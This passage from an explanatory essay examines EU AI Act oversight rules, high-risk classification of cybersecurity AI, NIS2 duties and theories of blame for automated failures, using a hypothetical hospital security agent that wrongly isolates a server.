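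Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. For remote biometric identification, however, two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, except in some policing and border control uses. Oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, and the provider may build some of the measures into the system. Article 14 sets no response time, but people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. Nobody could override an agent during a one-minute attack, so a regulator would have to decide whether limits, monitoring and later reversal provide effective oversight.

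*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for automation bias between providers and deployers, the organisations that use the systems. A vendor can warn a hospital's analysts about the bias, but the hospital decides how many alerts each analyst has to handle.

These requirements do not apply yet. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. These dates will not change if technical standards are late, and most are. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Systems on the market by the relevant date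 are covered only if their design later changes significantly, with a separate rule for public authorities. A vendor that keeps retraining its agent could lose that exemption.

Many defensive tools may never count as high-risk. The infrastructure rules cover safety components, and ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* reproduces the Act's explanatory statement that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples from electricity grids:

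| AI system | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Monitors the grid's communication networks and alerts security staff, separately from grid control | No |
| Detects anomalies to support decisions on critical functions, such as shutdown | Yes |
| Detects anomalies so that an operator can check them | No |

The last two are hard to tell apart, and none of the three disconnects equipment by itself. The hospital's agent probably falls outside these rules anyway, because they cover digital infrastructure, road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity, but not hospitals as such.

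The rules for products may cover more. Open Legal Blog Archive (2026) reports that the Commission's guidance names cybersecurity AI as potentially within their scope. Security software inside a bedside monitor might therefore be covered, while an agent the hospital buys separately for its whole network probably would not. The amended definition, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also includes components whose failure endangers health and safety, which is in tension with the exclusion for cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) date from May, before the amendment took effect.

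A hospital outside the AI Act still has legal duties under the EU's NIS2 directive of 2022, which covers healthcare providers. The directive requires an organisation's management to approve and oversee its cyber-security measures, and managers can be held liable for breaches of these duties.

The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires them to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its 2023 text excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities, so it does not require that judgement for military network defence. Other military rules and the law of armed conflict can still apply.

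### Blame and control

Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest operator, even one who had little control. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Her cases include Air France flight 447 and the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, where a panel light showed that the system had sent a valve the command to close, not whether the valve had closed.

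After an Uber self-driving car crashed in Tempe, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame because she was distracted, but Uber had chosen to delay the car's automatic braking and to have only one operator on board.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies. He argues that people cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, so the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable and help agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, he would require it to show that using the algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the planned oversight. The public would then review the agency's case.

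Green writes about government decisions, but his argument also applies to a hospital board that buys an agent because "an analyst approves every isolation". Before buying, the board should ask how many unsound requests analysts reject in tests. Full public review would be harder because publishing the agent's limits would help intruders. Independent reviewers could instead see the details and publish a summary.

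Neither argument shows that nobody should be responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias warned in 2004 of a "responsibility gap", in which a machine's makers and users cannot predict what it has learned to do, so it seems unfair to blame anyone. A company that never had to answer for its agent would have less reason to make it safe, and patients could not demand an explanation from anyone. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) propose that people should be able to trace an outcome to at least one person involved in the system's design or use who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for it. This would keep someone responsible without blaming whoever was watching.

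At the hospital, the accountable person could be the executive who signs the authority limits, provided they can pass the prediction test. An executive who signs without understanding the agent would still be a scapegoat, despite their seniority. Naming several people can also leave nobody feeling responsible. When Gaube and colleagues applied their oversight template to a hiring system, they found this risk with its two designated overseers.

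One named person does not have to take all the blame. Suppose the agent mistakes planned maintenance on the drug-order server for an attack and isolates the server. An analyst reconnects it after 90 minutes, and a patient misses a dose. An investigation could divide responsibility according to who had the power to prevent each failure:

| Failure | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The vendor released an update without testing it on routine maintenance | The vendor |
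| Nobody entered the maintenance in the calendar of planned changes | The manager in charge of that server |
| The limits let the agent isolate the server without asking, and no automatic rollback was in place | The executive who signed the limits |
| Two analysts were handling 7.6 alerts an hour | The manager who sets staffing |
| The analyst reached the alert too late | The analyst, if they saw the alert and had time to act |

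Records like those Kang and colleagues require, including tamper-evident logs and rehearsal results, would help investigators check each row. At that workload, an analyst had only a 29% chance of reconnecting the server in time. Unless the logs show that the analyst saw and ignored the alert, the people who set the staffing and the limits are mainly responsible for the delay.
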